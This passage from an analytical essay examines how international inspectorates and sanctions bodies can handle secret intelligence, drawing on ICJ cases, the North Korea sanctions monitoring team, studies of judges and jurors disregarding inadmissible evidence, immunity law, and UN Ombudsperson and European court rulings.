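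The judges repeatedly cited the Porter inquiry in explaining their conclusions on looting. They quoted its findings that officers had traded in Congo, that soldiers had imposed a tax on gold and that the commander of Ugandan forces had actively supported a diamond smuggling business. They held Uganda responsible for looting by its soldiers, but found no credible evidence that its government had a policy of exploiting Congo's resources. Their detailed reasons would stand without any of the UN panel reports, because the Porter inquiry supports them independently.

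The court thus gave the panel's claims weight only as far as later evidence confirmed them. Sanctions committees could do the same, but they will rarely have such good evidence, because few accused governments appoint judges to cross-examine their own generals and then accept the results.

James Kateka, the judge Uganda chose for the case, thought the court had weighed some sources unfairly. In his *Dissenting opinion of Judge ad hoc Kateka*, he notes that the court dismissed material on Kitona as coming from "an interested source". Congo had filed that material in a volume of more than 140 documents, and Uganda relied on the same volume to show Sudanese support for its enemies. Kateka thought the court should have treated those documents as admissions against Congo's interest. The objection has some force, but the volume collected reports by UN agencies, aid groups and the media, and a government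 that files such a collection has not necessarily admitted everything in it.

### The team that replaced the North Korea panel

Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel on North Korea, and the panel's mandate ended on 30 April 2024, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). That October, 11 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the panel's work. The governments that run the team also supply much of its information.

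The team's first report, MSMT's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025), attributes many claims to "an MSMT participating state" without naming it. Some of these claims are well supported even without that state's word. North Korea and Russia both acknowledged in April 2025 that North Korean troops had gone to Russia. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation, examined missile wreckage in Ukraine and identified it as North Korean from details such as the bolt pattern and Korean characters on some parts. However, the figure of at least 100 missiles transferred in 2024 comes only from a participating state.

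A participating state said that Russian ships had carried as many as 9 million rounds of ammunition from North Korea in 2024. The Open Source Centre, using public information, estimated 4.2 to 5.8 million between August 2023 and March 2025. The two figures do not cover the same kinds of ammunition, but the public estimate is much lower even though it covers a longer period. Without the secret information, a reader can be fairly confident that North Korea sent millions of rounds, but not that it sent 9 million in a year.

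The report's evidence that Russian air defence systems went to North Korea may be circular. The team attributes the claim to a participating state and cites a news article in which South Korea's top security adviser makes a similar claim. South Korea belongs to the team, and readers cannot tell whether it is the unnamed state. If it is, the article adds no independent evidence.

MSMT's latest report, *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (16 September 2026), estimates that North Korea has between 35,600 and 101,280 labourers in at least 17 countries, and that they earned its government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The team again used information from participating governments and open sources. It acknowledges that it cannot independently verify everything in the media reports it cites, but says that their content "corroborates the MSMT's understanding"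 of the labour programme and so supports high confidence. The media reports can corroborate that understanding only if they do not come from the same governments that shaped it, and the team does not say how it checked this.

It did give 35 countries advance notice, and it printed replies that contained substantial new information. This is a safeguard, because a host government can check the findings against its own visa and employment records. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea dismissed the team as a US-backed "ghost group". This attacks the team's standing but does not address its numbers.

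The old panel had political problems too. In *UN Panel of Experts*, former members told NK News that disputes between states could get evidence dropped and create resistance to investigating some suspected breaches. Kapoor adds that any Security Council member can block an expert's appointment without giving a reason. The new team avoids the Russian veto, but it also loses the scrutiny of governments that might have challenged the intelligence its members provide.

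Despite this, the team's claims are sometimes mistaken for the UN's. The participating governments released its second report, on North Korean hackers and IT workers, under their own names in MSMT's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report* (Greig, 2026) attributes that report to the United Nations, but also describes the team as led by the United States. According to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026), 11 countries and the European Union highlighted the team's findings in October 2026 and welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions. The United States and Australia belong to the team, so they helped supply the information, publish the findings and impose the penalties.

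Other countries have treated the reports more like leads. Greig writes that after the IT worker report, Argentina opened an investigation into suspected money laundering and froze some assets, and Pakistan opened a case against an alleged forger. Investigators in those countries can ask for payment records and question suspects, who can answer the charges in court. If those cases produce evidence, the team could cite it in a later report without relying on an unnamed state.

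## Whether deciders can set aside what they have seen

Officials can easily leave a secret tip out of a calculation of the odds, but it is harder to stop the tip from affecting how they judge the other evidence. If the people deciding about Building 7 have seen the intelligence service's photograph, a borderline drain test may look worse to them than to someone who has not seen it. Courts routinely ask judges and jurors to ignore things they have learned, and researchers have tested how well they do it.

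### Judges

In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave hypothetical cases to 265 American judges at five training conferences, who ruled alone and anonymously. In each case, some judges read only facts that the law let them use, while the others also read something they had to ignore.

| What the judges had to ignore | Rulings by judges who did not know it | Rulings by judges who knew it |
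|---|---|---|
| An injured man's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | Average award of $1,396,000 | Average award of $612,000 |
| The same man's demand for $10 million | Average award of $808,000 | Average award of $2,210,000 |
| A plaintiff's damaging admission to his lawyer | 56% found for him | 29% found for him |
| The sexual history of an alleged rape victim | 49% convicted | 20% convicted |
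| A plaintiff's old fraud convictions | Average award of $778,000 | Average award of $685,000 |
| Facts that prosecutors had promised not to use | 12 of 13 gave the minimum sentence | 6 of 13 gave the minimum sentence |
| What a police search turned up | 24% found good grounds to search | 28% found good grounds to search |
| A confession after police refused the suspect a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% convicted |

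Where the judges had to rule on admissibility, the right-hand column covers only those who excluded the information. The judges failed to disregard five of the seven kinds of information, although the effect of the old fraud convictions fell just short of statistical significance.

Excluding the information did not seem to weaken its influence much. In one case, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit, but a recording of a conversation with his lawyer showed that he had never asked for one. Of the judges who ruled the recording confidential, 29% found for him, compared with 25% of those who let the studio have it. Some judges wrote on the form that they would step down from such a case.

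The sentencing case comes closest to a lead-only promise. A man convicted of possessing methamphetamine agreed to help prosecutors, who promised not to use what he told them against him. He then revealed that he had helped to make the drug and that a 15-year-old girl had tried out batches of it. The prosecutors broke their promise and asked for a longer sentence. Thirteen of 15 judges refused, but those 13 gave him an average of 86 months. Of the judges who didn't know about the girl, all but one gave the minimum of 78 months, and one gave less. The numbers are small, but they suggest that a judge can enforce such a promise and still be swayed by the information it was meant to exclude.

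Judges were much better at setting aside the confession, which contained details that only the robber could have known, and the results of the search. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that the judges may have been more careful because a higher court was likely to review those rulings. The judges may also have had rules of thumb about searches, or demanded stronger proof to make up for what they knew. But the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. In the search case, it had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 30 percentage points, but only about a 21% chance of detecting a difference of 10 points.

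### Jurors

Researchers have studied jurors far more, usually by giving volunteers an invented trial. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably shifted verdicts toward the side it favored, and a judge's instruction to ignore it did not remove the effect. Giving a reason could help, depending on the reason. *Brain Lessons Limiting Instructions* (2025) quotes the 2006 paper's finding that instructions worked less well against evidence of guilt when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence had been obtained illegally.

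In *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024) asked 1,432 Americans to judge a man accused of stealing $5,200 from his employer's safe. The evidence was deliberately ambiguous, and the reported odds imply that about 56% found him guilty. When people also heard about an illegal phone tap in which he admitted the theft, the figure rose to about 94%.

Telling people to ignore the phone tap lowered the figure to about 82%, and explaining that the tap violated the man's constitutional rights worked no better. Admitting that ignoring the tap was hard and asking people to make an effort lowered it to about 75%, as did offering them 50 cents if they reached the same verdict as most people who had never heard of the tap. Even these two approaches removed only about half of the effect.

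The man's criminal record, by contrast, had no significant effect in any of five versions of the case. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) also found no significant effect from an old conviction in an invented murder trial. People seem to find it hardest to ignore information that bears directly on the disputed fact. The worker's account of Building 7 is much more like the tapped phone call than an old conviction.

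Sandberg and colleagues also looked for a better remedy. They combined four measures:

- Jurors promised at the start to ignore forbidden evidence.
- They gave advice to future jurors on how to do so.
- The judge explained why such an old conviction was of little relevance.
- The defence lawyer questioned the prosecution's motives for mentioning it.

Among 624 volunteers, the odds of a guilty verdict were 1.47 times as high after an ordinary instruction as after the full package. That result only just passed a lenient statistical test. Jurors who received the package also convicted slightly less often than those who had never heard of the old conviction, so the package may have made them more lenient in general rather than better at ignoring that conviction.

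These results suggest how to brief a council that has already seen secret information it should set aside. "The provider does not allow us to use this" is a procedural reason, like the one about the illegal phone tap. The council would probably be more likely to disregard the information if told that nobody has been able to test the source and that the provider may have wanted a particular result.

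### Experts who examine samples

Knowing about a case can affect what fingerprint examiners see, even though they work with physical traces. The same may be true of the chemists and image analysts an inspectorate also relies on.

In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) showed five experts fingerprints that they had once matched to suspects, this time in a context that suggested the match was a mistake. Only one still declared a match, The Psychologist reported. Three said that the prints did not match and one could not decide. In another early experiment, fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*.

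Five experts is a small sample, but other studies have found the same pattern. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review that found such bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines. Expertise does seem to help. In *Testing potential contextual bias effects during verification stage* (2009), context swayed fingerprint specialists less than novices, and it made the specialists more reluctant to declare a match. Context also has less effect when a print is clear, because there is little room for interpretation.

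Some forensic scientists argue that context makes their decisions more accurate. If most suspects who confess are guilty, an examiner who knows of the confession will be right more often. But whoever decides the case will then count the confession twice, once directly and once through the examiner's report. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model in which irrelevant information leads examiners to accept weaker matches, which markedly raises the risk of convicting an innocent person.

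The same thing could happen at Building 7. Suppose the field test is clearly positive at 3% of innocent plants and borderline at another 10%. A chemist who knows about the tip might report half of the borderline results as positive, raising the false positive rate from 3% to 8%. The inspectorate could then exclude the tip from its calculation and still be relying on it, because the tip had already affected the test result.

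### How far this applies to a council

None of these experiments involved diplomats. An ambassador on a council usually votes on instructions from home, so it may matter little whether the ambassador can disregard a photograph. The foreign ministry would have to disregard it too, and may see no reason to try, whereas the judges in the experiments had a professional duty to do so.

The results probably apply better to an inspectorate's technical staff. Measuring the composition of a uranium particle with a laboratory instrument leaves less room for interpretation than comparing a smudged fingerprint. But someone still has to judge whether the composition points to uranium conversion or to an innocent source, and that person may know what the intelligence contains.

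Real deciders also have more time than people filling in a questionnaire, can discuss a case, and may have to publish their reasons. Wistrich and colleagues cite some evidence that jurors ignore forbidden information better after deliberating together, though other evidence conflicts with this. But no higher court reviews most votes by an international council. If the judges were careful because their rulings could be reviewed, a council would do worse.

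The experiments measured whether the evidence influenced judges, not whether it led them to the wrong decision. The consultant really had told his lawyer that he never asked for the credit, so judges who let the recording sway them probably got closer to the truth. A council swayed by a true tip might also reach the right finding, but it would have broken its promise not to count a tip that the accused government could not respond to.

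### Keeping the secret away from people

People are bad at ignoring what they know, so it is safer not to tell deciders what they would have to ignore. Wistrich and colleagues recommend that one judge handle settlement talks and disputes over evidence while another decides the case. An inspectorate could do the same by having investigators who see the tip collect evidence and hand an open file to officials who have never seen the tip.

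This takes time, because the deciders have to learn the case from the beginning. When a federal court in New York switched to having one judge handle each case throughout, a committee of lawyers credited the change with cutting the civil caseload by nearly 40% in three years. Other things may have contributed, but the drop suggests that dividing a case among several judges can add a lot of time.

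The deciders may also know less about the subject. Baute spotted the forged Niger letters within hours partly because his team knew Iraq's nuclear programme so well, and an agency may have only a few people with that kind of knowledge. If they are all investigators, the deciders will have trouble noticing what is missing from the file. Investigators who believe the tip may leave out an innocent explanation without meaning to, so the accused government needs a chance to add to the file before anyone rules.

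A filter team can also protect the investigators by reading the secret material and passing on only what it has cleared, perhaps just an instruction to test the drains of Building 7 for certain compounds. Every further question must go back through the team, and the delay could give the accused government time to cover the evidence with concrete. The team needs security clearance and enough knowledge of chemistry to recognise which details matter.

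The instruction also reveals information, because an inspector sent to one drain among forty-one buildings will guess that somebody reported it. The filter team could hide its interest by asking for samples from ten buildings, but that would lengthen the inspection and add laboratory work. The team should also follow a fixed rule, such as passing on only places and compounds. Wistrich and colleagues point out that flexible rules on evidence encourage parties to show judges more evidence, which may sway the judges even if they then exclude it.

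Laboratories can keep a secret from their analysts more easily. *Biased and Biasing* describes a method called linear sequential unmasking, in which experts start with the evidence itself and see other relevant information only later. A handwriting expert, for example, forms an opinion of the disputed document before seeing the suspect's handwriting, as *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains. The FBI put more emphasis on working in this order after it wrongly matched a fingerprint to an American lawyer, Brandon Mayfield. An inspectorate could give its chemists numbered samples, including some from plants that nobody suspects, and tell them where the samples came from only after they report.

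A sealed record can do a similar job for the whole investigation. Before each test, the investigators write down what they know, why they want the test and which results would count as positive. They give this record to an official who does not work on the case. The paperwork might take an hour, and no expert has to be kept off the case. A reviewer can later see whether the investigators changed their criteria after getting the results, though the record does not prevent bias. The reviewer needs permission to read the secret parts, which the inspectorate should get from the provider in advance.

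The most thorough option is a second panel that makes the finding from the open file alone. American jury trials work somewhat like this, because the judge can screen the evidence before the jurors hear it. A second panel could easily add months, and in a small field it may be hard to find enough qualified people who have not heard the secret. Some secrets also become public, as the warehouse in Turquzabad did when Netanyahu described it to the UN General Assembly. Even panel members who have heard nothing will realise that the inspectors had some reason to choose Building 7.

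The panel might also find the open evidence too weak when the investigators are sure that the plant makes nerve agent. A lead-only rule then requires the organisation to follow the panel, which will be uncomfortable for everyone who has read the tip. Sealed records and numbered samples are probably enough for most reports, but the delay of a second panel is easier to justify when the finding is binding.

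### American immunity law

American courts have had to decide how separate a prosecution must be from testimony the government forced the defendant to give. In Kastigar v. United States (1972), the Supreme Court held that the government may force a person to testify if it gives up using the testimony, and anything derived from it, against that person. If it later prosecutes them, it must prove that its evidence came from wholly independent sources.

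Prosecutors tried hard to meet this test in the case of Oliver North, a White House aide. In 1987 North testified to Congress under immunity, on live television, about secret arms sales to Iran and support for rebels in Nicaragua. The prosecutors avoided the broadcasts, had other staff remove references to the testimony from their newspapers, and filed the evidence they already had with the court under seal. But many of their witnesses had followed the hearings. In United States v. North (1990), an appeals court in Washington set aside the convictions because the trial judge had not adequately checked whether the testimony had influenced the witnesses. The case ended the next year without a new trial.

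The problem in United States v. Allen (2017) was that a witness had been exposed to the defendants' compelled answers. British regulators had compelled two bank employees, Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti, to answer questions about manipulating the London Interbank Offered Rate, a benchmark interest rate. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Second Circuit Overturns Convictions of Two Former Rabobank Employees* recounts that the British authorities then disclosed those answers to Paul Robson, a colleague who was also under investigation. Robson later testified for the American prosecutors. A court convicted both defendants and sentenced Allen to two years in prison and Conti to a year and a day.

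After the trial, the judge held a two-day hearing on whether Robson's reading had tainted the case. Skadden (2017) reports that Robson testified, as did an FBI agent to whom he had passed information. The judge declined to apply the Washington court's standards and upheld the convictions. According to Clifford Chance's *Second Circuit Reverses LIBOR Convictions* (2017), the judge accepted Robson's denial that the answers had influenced him, and reasoned that Robson could have drawn on his own experience at the bank.

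The Second Circuit unanimously reversed this decision and dismissed the case. It held that the government must prove that reading the answers did not "shape, alter, or affect the evidence", which Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes is a "heavy burden". In its opinion, *United States of America v. Robson (Allen)* (2017), the court said a general denial from a witness who had materially changed his story after reading the answers was not enough.

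Kastigar would exclude the swabs from Building 7 if the inspectors had taken them only because of protected testimony, but a lead-only rule would allow them. The British promise in the Allen case was closer to a lead-only rule. According to JD Supra, it protected the men against direct use of their answers but not against "derivative use", meaning the use of evidence that investigators found by following up those answers.

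But Robson's evidence could have been a problem even under a lead-only rule. If he repeated things he had learned from the answers, his testimony was partly a copy of them. Similarly, if an inspector shows the service's report to an engineer at Building 7 and then asks what the engineer remembers, the inspectorate cannot tell how much of the reply is the engineer's own memory. It should take and seal the engineer's account before showing the report, and treat anything added later with suspicion. Robson's change of story mattered in court because there was an earlier version to compare it with.

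An inspectorate could also adopt this burden of proof. If someone who has seen the secret later gives evidence or interprets a test, the inspectorate should have to show that the secret did not affect the result. The experiments with judges support the appeals court's distrust of simple denials, since information the judges had themselves excluded still swayed many of them.

### Governments that already know

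All these arrangements depend on the organisation controlling who learns the secret, which it does not do when the deciders are a council of governments. The United States supplied the satellite pictures of North Korea in 1993 and also sat on the IAEA Board that judged North Korea's conduct. Even if the agency had withheld the pictures from the Board, the American delegation would have known what they showed. Other members may have their own satellites and informants, or an ally may have briefed them privately.

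The council could bar the government that provided the intelligence from voting on the finding, much as the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accuser from voting on whether to stop an inspection. But the provider may insist on staying anonymous, and its allies would still vote. Barring every government that had seen the intelligence could remove many of the members best able to understand the technical evidence, and nobody outside those governments could check who had seen it.

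Requiring written reasons would help a little, because a council would have to cite some evidence from the open file for each finding. But a government convinced by its own intelligence can nearly always find something in the file to cite. Judges in the experiments could likewise have defended many of their rulings from the admissible facts alone. The influence of the inadmissible information showed up only when the researchers compared their rulings with those of judges who had never seen it.

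A better safeguard is to stop the council from making a finding on its own. A panel of independent experts would first have to find a breach from the open file, and the council could then confirm or reject that finding. Governments could still block a finding because of secret intelligence or friendship with the accused. But they could not find a country in breach, however convinced they were of its guilt, unless the panel had already done so on evidence the country had been able to answer.

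## Ruling when only secret information remains

Sometimes even an independent panel will not have enough open evidence. At Building 7, the inspectors may find only fresh concrete, with nothing to confirm the intelligence service's photograph or its worker's account. The table lists six ways the inspectorate can then respond, starting with the one that relies least on the secret information.

| Response | What it rests on | What the accused government can answer |
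|---|---|---|
| No finding | The open file | Everything |
| Adverse inference | The government's refusal to give access or evidence | The request, and why it refused |
| Temporary measure | The secret, for a limited time | Little at first |
| Finding with a gist | The secret | A summary of the charge |
| Finding tested by a security-cleared advocate | The secret | Only what the advocate thinks to argue |
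| Finding on undisclosed material | The secret | Nothing |

Most of the law on using secret evidence this way comes from European courts and protects people and companies. A government accused of making nerve agent cannot claim the same human rights. But much of the courts' reasoning still applies, because it concerns how far anyone can trust evidence the accused has had no chance to challenge.

### Making no finding

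If the inspectorate makes no finding, it keeps its promise to the service and cannot condemn an innocent government on a false tip. It can still publish its non-secret evidence and keep the case open.

The EU's Court of Justice took a similar position in 2013, in its second judgment on Kadi, the financier whose property stayed frozen for over ten years. The UN had put him on its terrorism list in October 2001 at the request of the United States, and the European Commission kept him on the EU's list. According to the judgment, published on the legal database BAILII, the Commission had no evidence against him beyond the UN committee's summary of reasons.

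The judges held that the authority must prove its reasons and that the listed person need not disprove them. A court can ask for the evidence, including confidential evidence. If the authority cannot supply it, the court must decide "solely on the material which has been disclosed" and ignore any reason that this material does not support. Kadi won his case. *Commission v. Kadi*, a law journal note, explains that most of the reasons were detailed enough for him to answer, but nobody had produced any evidence for them.

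A few months later the court took the same approach to Fulmen, an Iranian company on the EU's sanctions list. The Council, in which EU governments decide on sanctions, argued that it could not reveal its confidential evidence. UK Human Rights Blog (2013) was sceptical of this, because the Council had not even asked the court for a way to show it the evidence in confidence. The Council had also made basic errors about the role of one of the company's directors. A court that has seen none of the secret evidence cannot tell whether an authority has strong evidence or hardly any.

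Making no finding does the most harm when the secret information is true, because the guilty government learns that it can avoid a finding by covering the evidence with concrete. A state with convincing intelligence may also decide to act alone. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, that Israel believed to be a nuclear reactor. The IAEA learned of the suspicion only after the attack. Israel might have bombed the building even if it had expected a quick finding from the agency, since an inspection would have warned Syria, but it had little reason to expect one.

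### Drawing an inference from refusal

Refusing access can itself be a breach, as the IAEA's Board found in North Korea's case in 1993. An inspectorate that draws an adverse inference goes further and concludes from the refusal that the government was hiding what its accusers allege.

Lawyers often trace this kind of reasoning to the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). In October 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. A naval officer testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto two Yugoslav ships shortly before the explosions. The judges held that his testimony did not prove that those ships had mined the channel with Albania's help, and that such a serious charge required more certainty.

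Britain also argued that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The judges refused to assume this merely because Albania controlled the waters, and they did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. But a state's control of its territory often prevents the victim from getting direct proof, so the judges allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". The inferences still had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt".

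Albania had watched the channel closely and had fired towards British cruisers there in May 1946. After the British navy found the minefield, Albania protested about the British ships but not about the mines. The court also sent experts to the coast to test whether lookouts would have noticed the minelayers. On a moonless night, people at one lookout post could hear the motor of a small, blacked-out ship 1,800 metres away and see the ship at up to about 1,900 metres. The minelayers had come within about 500 metres of the coast and had needed at least two hours. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, and held Albania responsible.

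The court's inference did not rest on refused access, because Albania had let the experts in. Britain did withhold documents, pleading naval secrecy when the judges asked for naval orders about the ships' voyage. The court said it could draw no conclusions from this refusal that differed from what the events showed. The judgment therefore supports inferences from what a government did and what it could see, but gives much less support to treating silence as a sign of guilt.

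A refusal is strong evidence only if an innocent government would probably have agreed. Suppose the suspicion about Building 7 is 10% without the tip, and that guilty governments refuse an inspection 90% of the time while innocent ones with military secrets refuse 30% of the time. A refusal then raises the suspicion only to 25%. But suppose the inspectors offer to look only at the drains and let the government cover its equipment. If just 5% of innocent governments refuse this offer, and guilty ones refuse as often as before, a refusal raises the suspicion to 67%. An inspectorate that wants to rely on a refusal should first make its request as easy to accept as it can.

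Even then, the government may be hiding something other than nerve agent, such as smuggled machine tools. The inspectorate can reduce this risk by asking for access to one drain instead of the whole site.

### The razed building in Syria

After the bombing of Dair Alzour, Syria cleared the ruins and put up another building on the site. In April 2008 the United States gave the IAEA intelligence, including photographs, and said that the destroyed building had been a reactor built with North Korean help. Syria said it had been a non-nuclear military building.

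Syria let inspectors visit once, in June 2008. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium came from the missiles Israel had used, which the agency considered unlikely. Syria then refused further access to the site and to three others that might have been connected with it.

In May 2011 the director general reported that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The report compared what the agency knew about the building and its water supply with what a reactor of the alleged type would need. Some of this information came from satellite pictures and the visit, but much came from governments.

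On 9 June 2011 the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and reported it to the UN Security Council, which took no action. Unlike in North Korea's case, the Board named the undeclared activity itself, the construction of a reactor, as a breach. In doing so, it stated as fact what the director general had called "very likely".

Requiring complete certainty would have rewarded Syria for clearing the site, and Syria did need to explain the uranium particles. But it could dispute the particles much more easily than the intelligence. The Board could at least have kept the words "very likely" in its finding.

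More physical evidence came over a decade later. In 2024 the agency took samples at three sites that might have been linked to Dair Alzour. In September 2025 it reported that the samples from one site contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities said they had no information to explain the particles, but they let inspectors take more samples in June 2025 and promised to cooperate.

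The particles support the suspicion that Syria had undeclared nuclear work, though they don't prove that the destroyed building was a reactor. A government with no reason to protect Assad can help the agency trace them. This is a good reason to keep a file open whether or not there has been a finding.

### Acting for a limited time

If the secret information seems convincing and the danger is near, the inspectorate could order a temporary measure, such as closing Building 7 for a month while it looks for open evidence. Suppose a month's closure does 20 units of harm if the tip is false, and leaving a real nerve agent line open does 100. By the earlier formula, closure is justified when the tip has more than about a 17% chance of being true. The service's report put the chance at 31%, which is high enough to close the building for a month but too low for a finding.

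If the inspectorate keeps renewing the measure, after five months an innocent plant will have suffered 100 units of harm, as much as from a false finding, though nobody has had to prove anything. The measure should therefore expire unless the inspectorate produces new evidence, and repeating the old tip should not count.

A UN terrorism listing is a preventive measure with no fixed end date. It freezes a person's assets and bans them from travelling. Any state can propose a name for the list of people and groups associated with al-Qaeda or Islamic State. The state gives a statement of its case to a committee of the Security Council's 15 members and marks what the committee may disclose. All 15 must agree to the listing. The committee then publishes a summary of reasons based on the parts it may disclose, so the listed person may see only a fraction of the case.

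In the early years, the UN gave people on its sanctions list no notice, no reasons and no way to appeal. *UN Sanctions, Human Rights and the Ombudsperson* (O'Reilly, 2013) summarises a talk by Kimberly Prost, the first Ombudsperson. The Ombudsperson reviews requests to leave the list. The Security Council created the post in 2009, the year after the EU court first ruled for Kadi.

Prost had to devise her own test, because the Council had said little about the standard except that it should not be a criminal one. She asked whether there was sufficient information to provide "a reasonable and credible basis" for the listing. The question is whether the person belongs on the list now, so petitioners can offer new evidence, including evidence that they have cut their ties. The UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism wanted a different standard.

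The Ombudsperson spends four to six months gathering information and another two to four months in dialogue with the petitioner, which usually includes an in-person interview. States can show her confidential material under access agreements, but she may not pass it on to the petitioner or the committee. She could therefore be unable to explain a case that rests largely on such material. Prost said in 2013 that this had not yet happened, because every petitioner in a completed case had known the charges fully.

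Vague claims from a state do not support a listing before the Ombudsperson, however good the evidence the state withholds. This rule resembles the EU court's in Kadi's case. It mattered because the United States had proposed many of the names but had not signed an access agreement by May 2013. Prost thought the lack of an agreement did not harm petitioners, but worried that it kept her from assessing cases properly. She also gave no weight to information if she found, by the same test, that it came from torture.

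If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the name comes off the UN list after 60 days unless all 15 committee members agree to keep it or someone refers the case to the Security Council. Members must decide whether to oppose a recommendation that may rest partly on material they have not seen. Kadi was removed this way in October 2012. In March of that year, an American court had upheld his separate listing by the United States.

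According to the United Nations' *Report of the Office of the Ombudsperson* (2024), the office had accepted 111 petitions by 28 March 2024. Of the 100 completed, 70 succeeded and 30 failed, and the successful ones led to the removal of 65 people and 28 entities from the list. The office also had 22 access agreements or arrangements, plus one ad hoc.

This success rate doesn't mean that 70% of the original listings were mistakes. Some petitioners had probably changed since they were listed, and people with a weak case may not have applied. Petitions also failed more often after the early years. In O'Reilly's summary, only one of the first 27 concluded cases ended with the listing retained. But the committee removed 93 people and entities after a review of whether the information still justified their listing. A temporary measure should require that review at fixed intervals, without waiting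 for a petition.

The review also depends on governments answering. In the six months to March 2024, the Ombudsperson requested information from seven states that had proposed names. Five replied, and four gave relevant information. Some of the replies gave only the state's position on the request.

### Giving the accused a gist

A finding that relies on secret information is easier to defend if the accused knows the substance of the charge. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), eleven foreign nationals complained that Britain had detained them as suspected international terrorists. Britain could not deport most of them because they might face torture or other ill-treatment. A special tribunal had reviewed their detention, relying partly on evidence they never saw.

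The judges held that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to give his lawyers useful instructions, although sources and details can stay secret. For example, it would be enough to tell him that he was accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, because he could then offer an alibi if he had one. In four of the eleven cases, the government had disclosed too little. Two of these involved suspected fundraising, where it had revealed evidence about the money but not the evidence linking the money to terrorism.

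Later that year Britain's highest court applied the ruling to control orders, which restrict where suspects may go and whom they may meet. Law Gazette's *Closed material* reports that a hearing could be fair even if the suspect wasn't told the details or sources of the evidence, as long as the suspect could still give effective instructions. General assertions were not enough when the case depended decisively on secret material. According to vLex's *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury*, a judge extended the requirement to a bank in 2010, despite the Treasury's objection that this gave the bank too much. If a bank needs to know the essential allegations to defend itself, a government probably does too.

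At Building 7, a useful gist might be that the plant made a named compound on the ground floor between March and June. The government could then respond with delivery notes and shift records. It could not respond to a gist that mentioned only "indications of prohibited activity". But if only four people worked on that floor in those months, the useful gist could put the source's life in danger. The service may be able to widen the dates or leave out the floor. If no safe version gives the government enough detail to respond, the inspectorate should drop the finding rather than make it without a useful gist.

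Disclosure can also strengthen the service's case. The service's report is four times as likely if Building 7 makes nerve agent as if it does not. Suppose an innocent government, once it knows the charge, can disprove a false report three times out of four, and a guilty government can never disprove a true one. A report that the government fails to disprove is then 16 times as likely if the building makes nerve agent as if it does not, and raises a 10% suspicion to 64%. The same report, kept secret, raises it only to 31%. In Kadi's case, the EU judges allowed courts to consider a summary when security prevents full disclosure, but told them to assess how far the secrecy reduces the weight of the evidence.

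Authorities still try to avoid giving even a gist of their evidence. The EU put MegaFon, a Russian telecoms operator, on a sanctions list of entities that directly support Russia's military and industrial complex. Global Sanctions' *AG Biondi opinion in MegaFon* (2026) reports that the Council said it did not have to notify the company of its reasons and evidence, and cited only the criterion for being listed. The General Court, the EU's lower court, accepted that everybody could be presumed to know that a major operator supports the military complex in wartime. In September 2026 an advocate general, who advises the higher court, called this a serious breach of due process and recommended annulling the sanctions on MegaFon. The allegation against MegaFon may well be true, but a company told only the legal category has few specific claims it can rebut.

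### Sending in a cleared advocate

A lawyer with a security clearance can read secret evidence that the accused government cannot see. The lawyer might notice that two reports repeat the same worker's account or that a photograph is older than the intelligence service says. The lawyer can also argue that the service should disclose more.

Once British special advocates have read the secret material, they generally need permission to communicate with the person they represent. Like the special counsel at the Lebanon tribunal, they can therefore miss a detail that only the accused would recognise as important. The judges in A and Others therefore treated special advocates as a useful addition to a gist but not a replacement for one.

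Britain has courts with vetted staff, and had enough of them to meet demand in the year to June 2025, according to a UK government report. An inspectorate would have to find advocates acceptable to both the service and the accused government. If the service chose them alone, as the provider effectively could at the Lebanon tribunal, the accused government would have little reason to trust them.

Secret hearings can also turn out to be unnecessary. In Bank Mellat's 2013 appeal, the Treasury persuaded the UK Supreme Court to read a secret judgment in a closed session. The court then reported that nothing in the judgment had affected its reasoning on the appeal.

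Safeguards can sometimes make up for the accused's inability to fully test evidence. In Al-Khawaja and Tahery v. United Kingdom (2011), the European Court of Human Rights considered convictions based on statements from witnesses who did not appear. It held that a trial is not automatically unfair when such a statement is the only evidence or is decisive, meaning likely to determine the outcome. But the court must then examine the trial very carefully, and strong safeguards must make up for the witness's absence.

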